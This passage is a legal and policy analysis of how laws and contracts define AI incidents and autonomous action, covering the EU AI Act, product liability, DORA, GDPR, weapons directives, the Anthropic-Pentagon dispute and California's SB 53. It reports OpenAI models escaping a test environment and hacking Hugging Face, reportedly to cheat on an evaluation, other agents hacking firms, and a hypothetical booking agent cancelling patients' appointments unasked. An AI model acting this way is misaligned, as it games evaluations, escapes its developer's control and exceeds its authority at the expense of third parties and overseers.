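*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main definitions in use. The table compares three of them, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported cases) and the EU AI Act, which defines a "serious incident".

| | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act |
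|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Its "development, use or malfunction" played a part | It is "implicated" | There was an "incident or malfunctioning" |
| Link to harm | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | An allegation is enough | "Directly or indirectly leads to" |
| Health | Any injury or harm | Any harm or near harm | Death or serious harm |
| Critical infrastructure | Any disruption | Not listed separately | Serious and irreversible disruption |
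| Rights | Human rights, plus laws on fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Not listed | EU law protecting fundamental rights |
| Property and environment | Any harm, including to communities | Any harm or near harm | Serious harm |

The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. When the nurse notices the missing allergy, the OECD would call the event a hazard, while the AI Incident Database would accept it as an incident. It would not be a serious incident under the EU AI Act, which generally requires harm. Part of California's definition of "critical safety incident" does not require harm.

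Including alleged harm makes sense for a database that collects news reports, but it would be risky in a contract, where an accusation could trigger a payment before anyone had investigated.

The EU definition is partly circular, because a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to certain harms, and the Act does not define "incident". The text lists "incident" as an alternative to "malfunctioning", although Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises the test as requiring a malfunction. Draft guidance from the European Commission seems to support the broader reading, in which no malfunction is needed. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A misclassification can be an ordinary error by a system that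 meets its specification. One listed harm is enough, as *AI Act incident notification* points out, and the Act does not rank the harms.

### Testing the words on a delayed diagnosis

Suppose a radiologist finds a spot on a patient's lung and recommends another scan in three months. An AI summary of the radiologist's report says no follow-up is needed. The patient's doctor reads only the summary, and another doctor discovers the cancer nine months later.

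The summary did not harm the patient directly, because the first doctor could have opened the radiologist's report. To decide whether it did so indirectly, a court might ask whether the delay would have happened anyway. The hospital can't rerun the case, but it can compare similar ones. Suppose its doctors miss 20% of recommended scans when the summary is accurate and 70% when it is wrong. If the cases are otherwise alike, the chance that the wrong summary made the difference in a given missed scan is:

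(70% − 20%) ÷ 70% ≈ 71%

If the doctors checked reports more carefully and missed only 30% of scans after a wrong summary, the chance that the summary caused a given miss would be (30% − 20%) ÷ 30%, or about 33%. A court that required the summary to be more likely than not the cause would find causation only in the first case. If "indirectly leads to" requires only a contribution, both cases might count. The Act does not specify which test applies, but it sets a lower standard for reporting. A provider must report once there is a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, and 33% might be enough.

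"Serious harm" is harder to apply. The patient already had cancer, so the harm is whatever difference the delay made. If the delay cut the chance of surviving five years from 80% to 65%, about 15 more of every 100 such patients would die within five years, which is plainly serious. But nobody could tell for years whether this patient was one of them, and the provider must generally report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The Act does not say whether a reduced chance of survival is itself harm to health.

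A list of serious outcomes would help with some cases. The EU's rules on clinical studies of medical devices, for example, count life-threatening illness, permanent impairment and a longer hospital stay as serious. A hospital could check its records for these outcomes, though the list would not settle what to do about a lost chance.

### The EU's guidance and deadlines

Many terms in the definition are undefined or vague, according to DLA Piper (2025), and companies have complained that this makes it hard to build a reporting system. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. It expected to finalise the guidance in time for 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, but it does not appear to have published a final version.

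Under the European Commission's draft guidance, providers would have to report only significant, large-scale infringements of fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). A biased hiring tool's rejection of one applicant would presumably not have to be reported, although the Act's own definition has no such threshold.

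The duty's start date is also uncertain. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, with shorter deadlines of 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It was due to apply from August 2026. The EU then passed the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to a European Parliament summary, the Omnibus postpones obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and on AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

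The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so its original date seems to stand. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a vendor could argue that it has nothing to report until those sections apply.

The hospital's vendor might never have to report the delayed diagnosis under Article 73. Software that only drafts notes may not be high-risk. If the summariser is a medical device, the Act as passed in 2024 requires reports under Article 73 only for infringements of rights, and leaves harm to health to the separate reporting system for devices.

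Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists similar deadlines for them, plus a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention such breaches.

This duty has already caused disputes. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems",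 and the law is not entirely clear on how severe an incident must be to require a report. By October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and lawyers disagreed about the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews).

### Defective products

Product liability law doesn't need a specification to identify a defect, because it compares a product with what the public can expect of it. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The directive explicitly covers software, including AI. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove the defect, the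 damage and the causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

A court decides what safety people can expect by considering factors such as the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and its ability to learn or gain features after sale. Under the previous directive, from 1985, courts judged a product as it was when the maker put it into circulation. The new directive also covers the period afterwards if the maker keeps control of the product, for example by supplying updates.

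Suppose the hospital installs safe software in January and the vendor's March update introduces the page-20 fault. The vendor can't defend itself by proving the software was safe in January. It could also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. But a better version doesn't by itself make an older one defective, so the vendor could release a model with half the hallucinations without admitting the current one is unsafe.

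The directive presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. A screen that goes blank during surgery would probably qualify, but a fluent summary with one wrong dose probably would not, because it shows no visible sign of a fault. A claimant harmed by the summary could instead rely on a separate presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, but would still have to show that a defect was likely.

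The vendor might also argue that a wrong summary is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper's column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A patient could reply that the defect lies in the software that generated the summary, and software is a product. That reply looks stronger, but the courts have not settled the question.

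Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses such as death, injury and damage to property. The patient could therefore sue the vendor over the delayed diagnosis. The hospital would still have to rely on its contract to get its money back.

### Numeric thresholds for banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) shows how a law can use numbers instead of words like "serious". It requires banks and other financial firms to report major IT incidents, whether or not AI was involved. Its detailed rules include the thresholds below, which *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) recommends as a model for AI.

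Suppose a bank has 400,000 clients, all in one country, and an update to its fraud-detection software wrongly blocks some of their payments.

| Test | Threshold | The bank's incident | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients affected | More than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients | 30,000 (7.5%) | No |
| Duration | More than 24 hours | 26 hours | Yes |
| Geographic spread | At least two EU member states | One | No |
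| Cost | More than €100,000 | €80,000 | No |

An incident that affects critical services generally counts as major if it meets at least two thresholds. This incident does not meet the thresholds for reputational damage or data loss, so the bank does not have to report it as major. It would have to if the cost were €110,000 instead of €80,000. It would also have to if the same fault recurred within six months and cost another €80,000, because firms must add up related failures with a common cause, and the total would be €160,000.

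An auditor can check most of this from client records, system logs and invoices, and the bank does not have to decide whether its software malfunctioned or made a mistake. Costs are easier to dispute because a bank near the limit has a reason to underestimate them.

These numbers suit banks because most banking failures become worse as they spread. A hospital couldn't wait until an error had affected 10% of its patients, because even one death is serious. It could set different reporting thresholds, such as one death, one extra night in hospital or the same error in five summaries within a month.

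### Harms with no single incident

Gomez and colleagues are mainly concerned with harm that no single event reveals. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented cases. Under these criteria, five cases warranted escalation, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign.

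Harms that accumulate are hard to classify. At the peak, users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour. A single image might rate as moderate harm, but Gomez and colleagues rate the whole pattern as severe. DORA's requirement to add up related failures would cover a pattern like this, but the EU AI Act has no working equivalent.

Some harms also have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If this counted as an incident, OpenAI would have to report it continuously. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal rate and requiring a report when it rises abnormally. A hospital could do the same. If wrong summaries usually contribute to two delayed diagnoses a month, six in one month would trigger a report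 even if no patient had suffered serious harm.

This proposal is sensible, but harm at a normal rate is not necessarily acceptable. A company with a bad product would start from a high baseline, so the hospital would also need an upper limit that did not depend on past performance.

The ten cases are weaker evidence that the criteria themselves work. To escalate on severity, a case had to reach level 4 out of 5. The deepfake and psychological cases both escalated, yet neither reached level 4 in any category of harm when the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions. They attribute this to gaps in the scale, which doesn't adequately cover distress or loss of dignity. They also accept that other assessors might have judged the cases differently.

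### How consistently people classify incidents

There is little direct evidence on whether two coders would classify the same AI incident the same way. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes because its founders expected reasonable people to disagree, but nobody has applied any one scheme to the whole database, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Their discussion gives no rates of agreement between coders, though such rates are available for hallucinations. One scheme lets coders mark a cause as "known" or "potential", which records their uncertainty but doesn't show whether a second coder would choose the same cause.

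Even the number of incidents depends on how editors divide events. Gomez and colleagues list one database entry for the Grok images, although thousands of users made them, and four for a set of influence operations funded by Russian military intelligence. An insurer that treated each entry as one loss would count the Russian operations four times and the Grok images once. Sidhu and colleagues list how to divide events as an open problem in the field, along with whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

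The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. As with Charlotin's database of court cases, the increase may partly reflect better reporting, since members of the public can submit incidents and a leaderboard encourages them to submit more. Company incident counts also depend partly on what people notice and report. In one study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

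Classification schemes can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods that existed before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Categories based on harm should last longer, because they don't depend on which technology caused the harm.

### Reporting rules in twenty jurisdictions

Few governments require anyone to report these events. In July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A year later, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the laws, guidance and draft bills of the EU and 19 countries and territories, excluding the United States and China.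 Of its 105 records on serious incidents, 27 were provisions that required or recommended some form of reporting, and the other 78 were cases where the researchers had searched and found no such provision.

These are counts of records, not countries. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had no reporting duty. France and Germany had none beyond EU law. Outside the EU, no binding reporting duty on AI providers was yet in force.

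Many of the 27 provisions would be hard to enforce. Only six set a definite time limit, and 19 named no consequence for failing to report. Three had both a time limit and a consequence: two in EU law and one in a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts.

Policymakers may leave out a penalty deliberately. An Indian advisory committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" so that firms would disclose problems early. This approach could produce more reports than a threat of fines would, especially of embarrassing mistakes that outsiders would never discover, but it relies on the goodwill of the firms with the most to hide.

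Some governments have added AI to reporting systems they already run for cyberattacks, data breaches or financial crime. These systems have experienced staff and established contacts, but the events that trigger a report have not changed. An incorrect AI-written hospital summary that leaks no data and interrupts no service might not trigger one.

No jurisdiction in the study imposed a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the term but leaves the developer to judge whether a near miss matters enough to report. South Korea's voluntary guidance asks financial firms to report immediately if an AI incident that could spread through the financial system "may occur".

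## Autonomous action as the absence of human involvement

In laws and contracts about AI, "autonomous" can mean that no person decides what a system does, or that the system goes beyond what people allowed, such as by exceeding its instructions. The first meaning can be harder to apply than it seems, because people can be involved to any degree, and sometimes only nominally.

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads referral letters and recommends which patients can safely wait longer for a specialist. An employee must approve each recommendation and approves 300 an hour, or one every 12 seconds. At 250 words a minute, the employee can read about 50 words of each letter. The hospital can truthfully say that a person approved every case, but the tool is probably making most of the decisions. Speed alone doesn't prove this, because some checks, such as confirming that a form is signed, can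 be done properly in 12 seconds.

### Driver assistance and self-driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly |
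| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

A driving automation level describes the role that the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does. A Level 2 system is still Level 2 if the driver falls asleep and nobody is watching the road. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says manufacturers and operators have misreported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, the term for Levels 3 to 5, and vice versa.

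NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers Level 2 systems as well as Levels 3 to 5. It applies if the system was on at the time of the crash or at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so nobody has to decide who was driving. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or sets off an airbag.

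An auditor can apply the 30-second rule from the vehicle's log without knowing what the driver was doing. But the rule also counts crashes that the system did nothing to cause. For example, a truck might rear-end a car waiting at a red light with the system on, or a driver might switch the system off and run a red light 20 seconds later. NHTSA can tolerate this because it uses the reports to choose which crashes to examine more closely. The same rule would be unfair in a contract that used it to decide who pays.

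California's case against Tesla was about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which the company used to sell driver-assistance features that a driver has to supervise. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's conclusion that this marketing was misleading (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars, but the department gave the company time to make changes.

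In February 2026 the department decided not to suspend the licence (Associated Press, *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state*, 2026). By then Tesla had added "supervised" to its references to Full Self-Driving and had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had argued that the department had known about the names for years (Electrek, 2026), but the department's knowledge is weak evidence of what buyers understood by them.

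The department could decide the case without a general definition of autonomy, because the issue was what the names would lead buyers to believe. "Level 2" would have been accurate but meaningless to most buyers. "Supervised" is clearer, although it describes only what drivers should do.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. If "solely" is read literally, a company could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". At 300 approvals an hour and an hourly wage of €30, this would cost 10 cents per decision.

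The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed a similar loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gives banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know more about her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

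According to the court's reasons, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in the law's protection, because the bank may not be able to explain the score and the agency, which can, would not officially be making a decision. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read the GDPR's rule as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

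"Draws strongly" is harder to evade than "solely", but less definite. A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases is presumably covered, and one that follows it in 60% may not be. New York City's phrase for hiring tools, "substantially assist or replace", is similarly indefinite.

A reviewer's high rate of agreement can also result from the tool usually being right. Suppose 2% of the hospital tool's recommendations are wrong. Out of 300 recommendations, a careful reviewer would reject 6 and a careless one would reject none, so both would follow the tool in almost all cases. A court that looked only at the rate of agreement would treat good supervision of a good tool much like no supervision.

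### Autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from a human operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) compares three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", it selects its own targets, but an operator can watch and stop it. With a human "out of the loop", also called full autonomy, it selects and attacks targets without either safeguard.

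The directive does not ban any of these, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this doesn't require a human in the loop or manual control of the weapon. A commander could study an area, decide that using the weapon there would be lawful, and launch it to find its own targets. The commander would have exercised judgment but might never have seen the target.

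The definition is fairly measurable for someone with access to the weapon, because engineers can establish whether the weapon can attack without an operator. "Appropriate" judgment is a standard, and reasonable officers could disagree about what meets it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

These distinctions became part of a contract dispute between the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute began. Anthropic's usage policy for the military had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful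 uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. According to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), he objected to the wording "all lawful uses" because US law permits some domestic surveillance. Under that wording, the limits on Claude would also change whenever the law did.

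Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, called Anthropic's limits "just not workable" and said the military did not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. The Pentagon might worry about a ban on autonomous weapons because of missile defence. An incoming missile may leave too little time for a person to approve each interception, so a simple ban could rule out a use that hardly anyone objects to.

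The two sides give different accounts of how Anthropic would have handled this. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* cites people familiar with the administration as saying that Amodei suggested the Pentagon check with Anthropic during an attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defence. An exception for missile defence would solve the immediate problem, but the contract would then have to define missile defence and "similar uses".

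The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing people from targeting decisions. Fortune (2026) suggested that its dispute with Anthropic might therefore rest on what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, the Pentagon had also repeatedly softened commitments in its drafts with phrases such as "as appropriate", which would have let the military judge when the commitments applied.

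President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026, after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from defence work.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes contract language that permits "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from directing autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That condition may remove much of the restriction, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which the Congressional Research Service explains is different from manual control. If no other law or policy requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't prohibit OpenAI's model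 from directing it independently.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that this reading appears incorrect. The published wording partly supports them. It dates Directive 3000.09 to January 2023 in a sentence about testing, but does not date the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control. The Pentagon can amend the directive itself, though it must tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days.

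OpenAI also relies on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, and the company says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. It is much easier to check where a model runs than whether a person exercised judgment. But checking the model's location may not be a perfect substitute for checking human judgment, since a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle act on instructions from a model in the cloud.

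Under OpenAI's arrangement, the company can at least look for violations, using its own automated filters and staff with security clearance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its policy. Anthropic's two bans were worded more clearly, but it would have struggled to find out whether anyone had broken them.

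According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI added language on 2 March after widespread criticism of the contract's vagueness. The new text bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it extends the ban to personal data that the government buys, which fills an important gap. But a ban on intentional surveillance might not cover one of Anthropic's concerns, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. To show a breach, an outsider would also need evidence of what officials meant to do, as with the Texas law on discrimination.

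The public still can't check most of this. The government completely blacked out the "System Oversight" section of an amendment to OpenAI's contract, which is among the documents behind The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement contains its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Where the litigation stands

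Anthropic sued in two courts because the government used two different laws against it. Both cases concern whether the government could lawfully label the company a supply-chain risk, so neither is likely to produce a definition of an autonomous weapon.

In California, the district court ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The court said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

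In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled against Anthropic on 25 September in the case under the other law. The majority held that the defense secretary had stayed within his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

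The strongest argument on the Pentagon's side holds even if Anthropic is not a saboteur. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. A vague ban would add to this uncertainty, because an officer might have to guess how Anthropic would read it. But the uncertainty is a reason to define the ban precisely or use another vendor, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch.

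### Testing the definitions on 300 approvals an hour

The table shows how each definition applies to a reviewer who approves one recommendation every 12 seconds. The closest equivalent under the driving rules is a driver who hardly watches the road. Under the weapons rules, the reviewer approves targets.

| Definition | Result | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| SAE levels | Poor supervision doesn't change the level | The system's design |
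| NHTSA's 30-second rule | The crash counts, however attentive the driver was | The vehicle's log |
| GDPR's "solely", read literally | Not automated, because a person approves each case | A record of the approvals |
| SCHUFA's "draws strongly" | Probably automated | How often decisions follow the recommendation |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not autonomous, if the weapon can't fire without approval | The weapon's design |
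| Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Probably allowed | Military records that Anthropic can't see |
| OpenAI's contract | Probably allowed, since the model isn't acting "independently" | Usage records and the policies in force |

The definitions that are easiest to check mostly don't depend on the quality of the human review. This does little harm in NHTSA's rule, which counts the crash however good the review was. It matters more where human approval takes a system outside the definition, because a company or an army can then avoid the restriction by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because the models were unreliable, and a 12-second look at each target would do little to fix that.

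The parties to a contract could test human review by inserting some recommendations that are known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer rejects. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. A minimum review time, such as two minutes per referral, is a weaker test because a bored employee can leave a letter open for two minutes without reading it.

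Suppose the hospital's reviewer handles 2,100 real recommendations in seven hours, of which 42 are wrong. If the reviewer catches 5 of 50 planted errors, they are probably catching about 4 of the 42 real ones. The hospital could set a minimum score and have an outsider run the test. The planted errors would have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones. Someone would also have to know the right answers, which is feasible for referral letters but harder for loans, since a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

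## Autonomous action as going beyond permission

People also call an AI agent autonomous when it does something nobody authorised. An agent can exceed its instructions while an employee watches, or work alone all night without exceeding them, so the amount of human involvement doesn't show whether this has happened.

Suppose the hospital gives an agent access to its booking system and tells it to reduce missed appointments. The agent sends reminders, as expected, but also cancels the appointments of 40 patients who didn't reply. This does reduce missed appointments, but the hospital never mentioned cancelling any.

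Access is a poor guide to permission. The vendor might argue that the agent had permission because the booking system let it cancel, which an engineer can check from the settings. But the agent needs to be able to cancel for patients who ask, just as a nurse needs a key to the medicine cupboard. The vendor might also argue that the instruction covered anything that reduced missed appointments, but on that reading a broad instruction permits nearly everything.

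The hospital would reply that its manager would have refused if the agent had asked. Judging the agent by what the manager would have allowed is closest to how the law treats human employees, who generally have authority to do what they reasonably believe their employer wants. But a hospital can claim after any bad result that it would have refused, and the manager's testimony may be the only evidence.

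A contract can remove some of the guesswork by listing actions that need approval, such as cancelling, paying, deleting records and contacting outsiders. An auditor can then compare the agent's log with the list. But the list will miss actions that nobody thought of, such as moving all 40 appointments to 3 a.m. without cancelling any.

### Whose permission counts

An agent may have its user's permission but not that of the website it visits. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermined its advertising.

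Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The judge found that Amazon had probably not authorised the access and that customers' consent made no difference, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

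On 4 August a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the order, concluding that it was the customer who had entered Amazon's computers. It did not decide whose permission prevails. The assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person, not a software tool (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

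The ruling was only a preliminary judgment about Amazon's chances of winning. Cooley points out that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose developer contacts the website directly. The court also left Amazon free to sue on other grounds, such as breach of contract.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, and told shoppers in a message that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

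The two sides disagree about what a shopping agent is. Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout, which nobody expects a shop to approve. The appeals court didn't choose between the comparisons. A website's terms are easy to look up, but its owner can change them at any time, and a customer who has clicked "agree" may not know that they cover agents.

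The court's reasoning works less well when an agent exceeds its user's instructions. If an agent breaks into a website that its user never mentioned, the user didn't intend to access that site, and the agent can't be the offender if it is only a tool. Unless a court treats the developer as the one who gained access, perhaps nobody has broken the federal law.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

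California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mostly avoids the question of permission. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the definition, which covers four kinds of incident.

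| Limb | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Death or bodily injury |
| 2 | A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Harm resulting from that risk |
| 3 | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| 4 | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

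A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

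Even the $1 billion test is open to some argument. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. But the enacted text has no such exclusion, and it defines property to include "intangible property". A cyberattack that cut a company's market value by $1 billion might therefore qualify.

The fourth limb applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers often test whether their models will deceive them, and having to report every deception these tests elicit would discourage them from testing. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so an incident could still count if a model deceived its developer during a test of its programming skills. The other three limbs have no exception for evaluations.

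### Applying the limbs to the Hugging Face case

The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face had not agreed to the break-in, and OpenAI had presumably asked the models to do well on the evaluation, but not by breaking into another company.

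SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If OpenAI's two models passed that threshold, the limbs apply as follows.

The first limb applies only if the models accessed, changed or took a frontier model's weights. This is conceivable, because Hugging Face stores the weights of many models. But the limb also requires death or bodily injury, and there are no reports that the break-in hurt anyone.

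Under the second limb, the models' conduct seems to fit the definition of a catastrophic risk in two ways, because they carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. But the scale of the harm does not fit, since nobody has reported dozens of casualties or anything close to $1 billion in damage.

A model that escapes fits most naturally under the third limb. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", but most people would say it includes two models breaking into another company without their developer's approval. The only reason the limb does not apply is that nobody was hurt.

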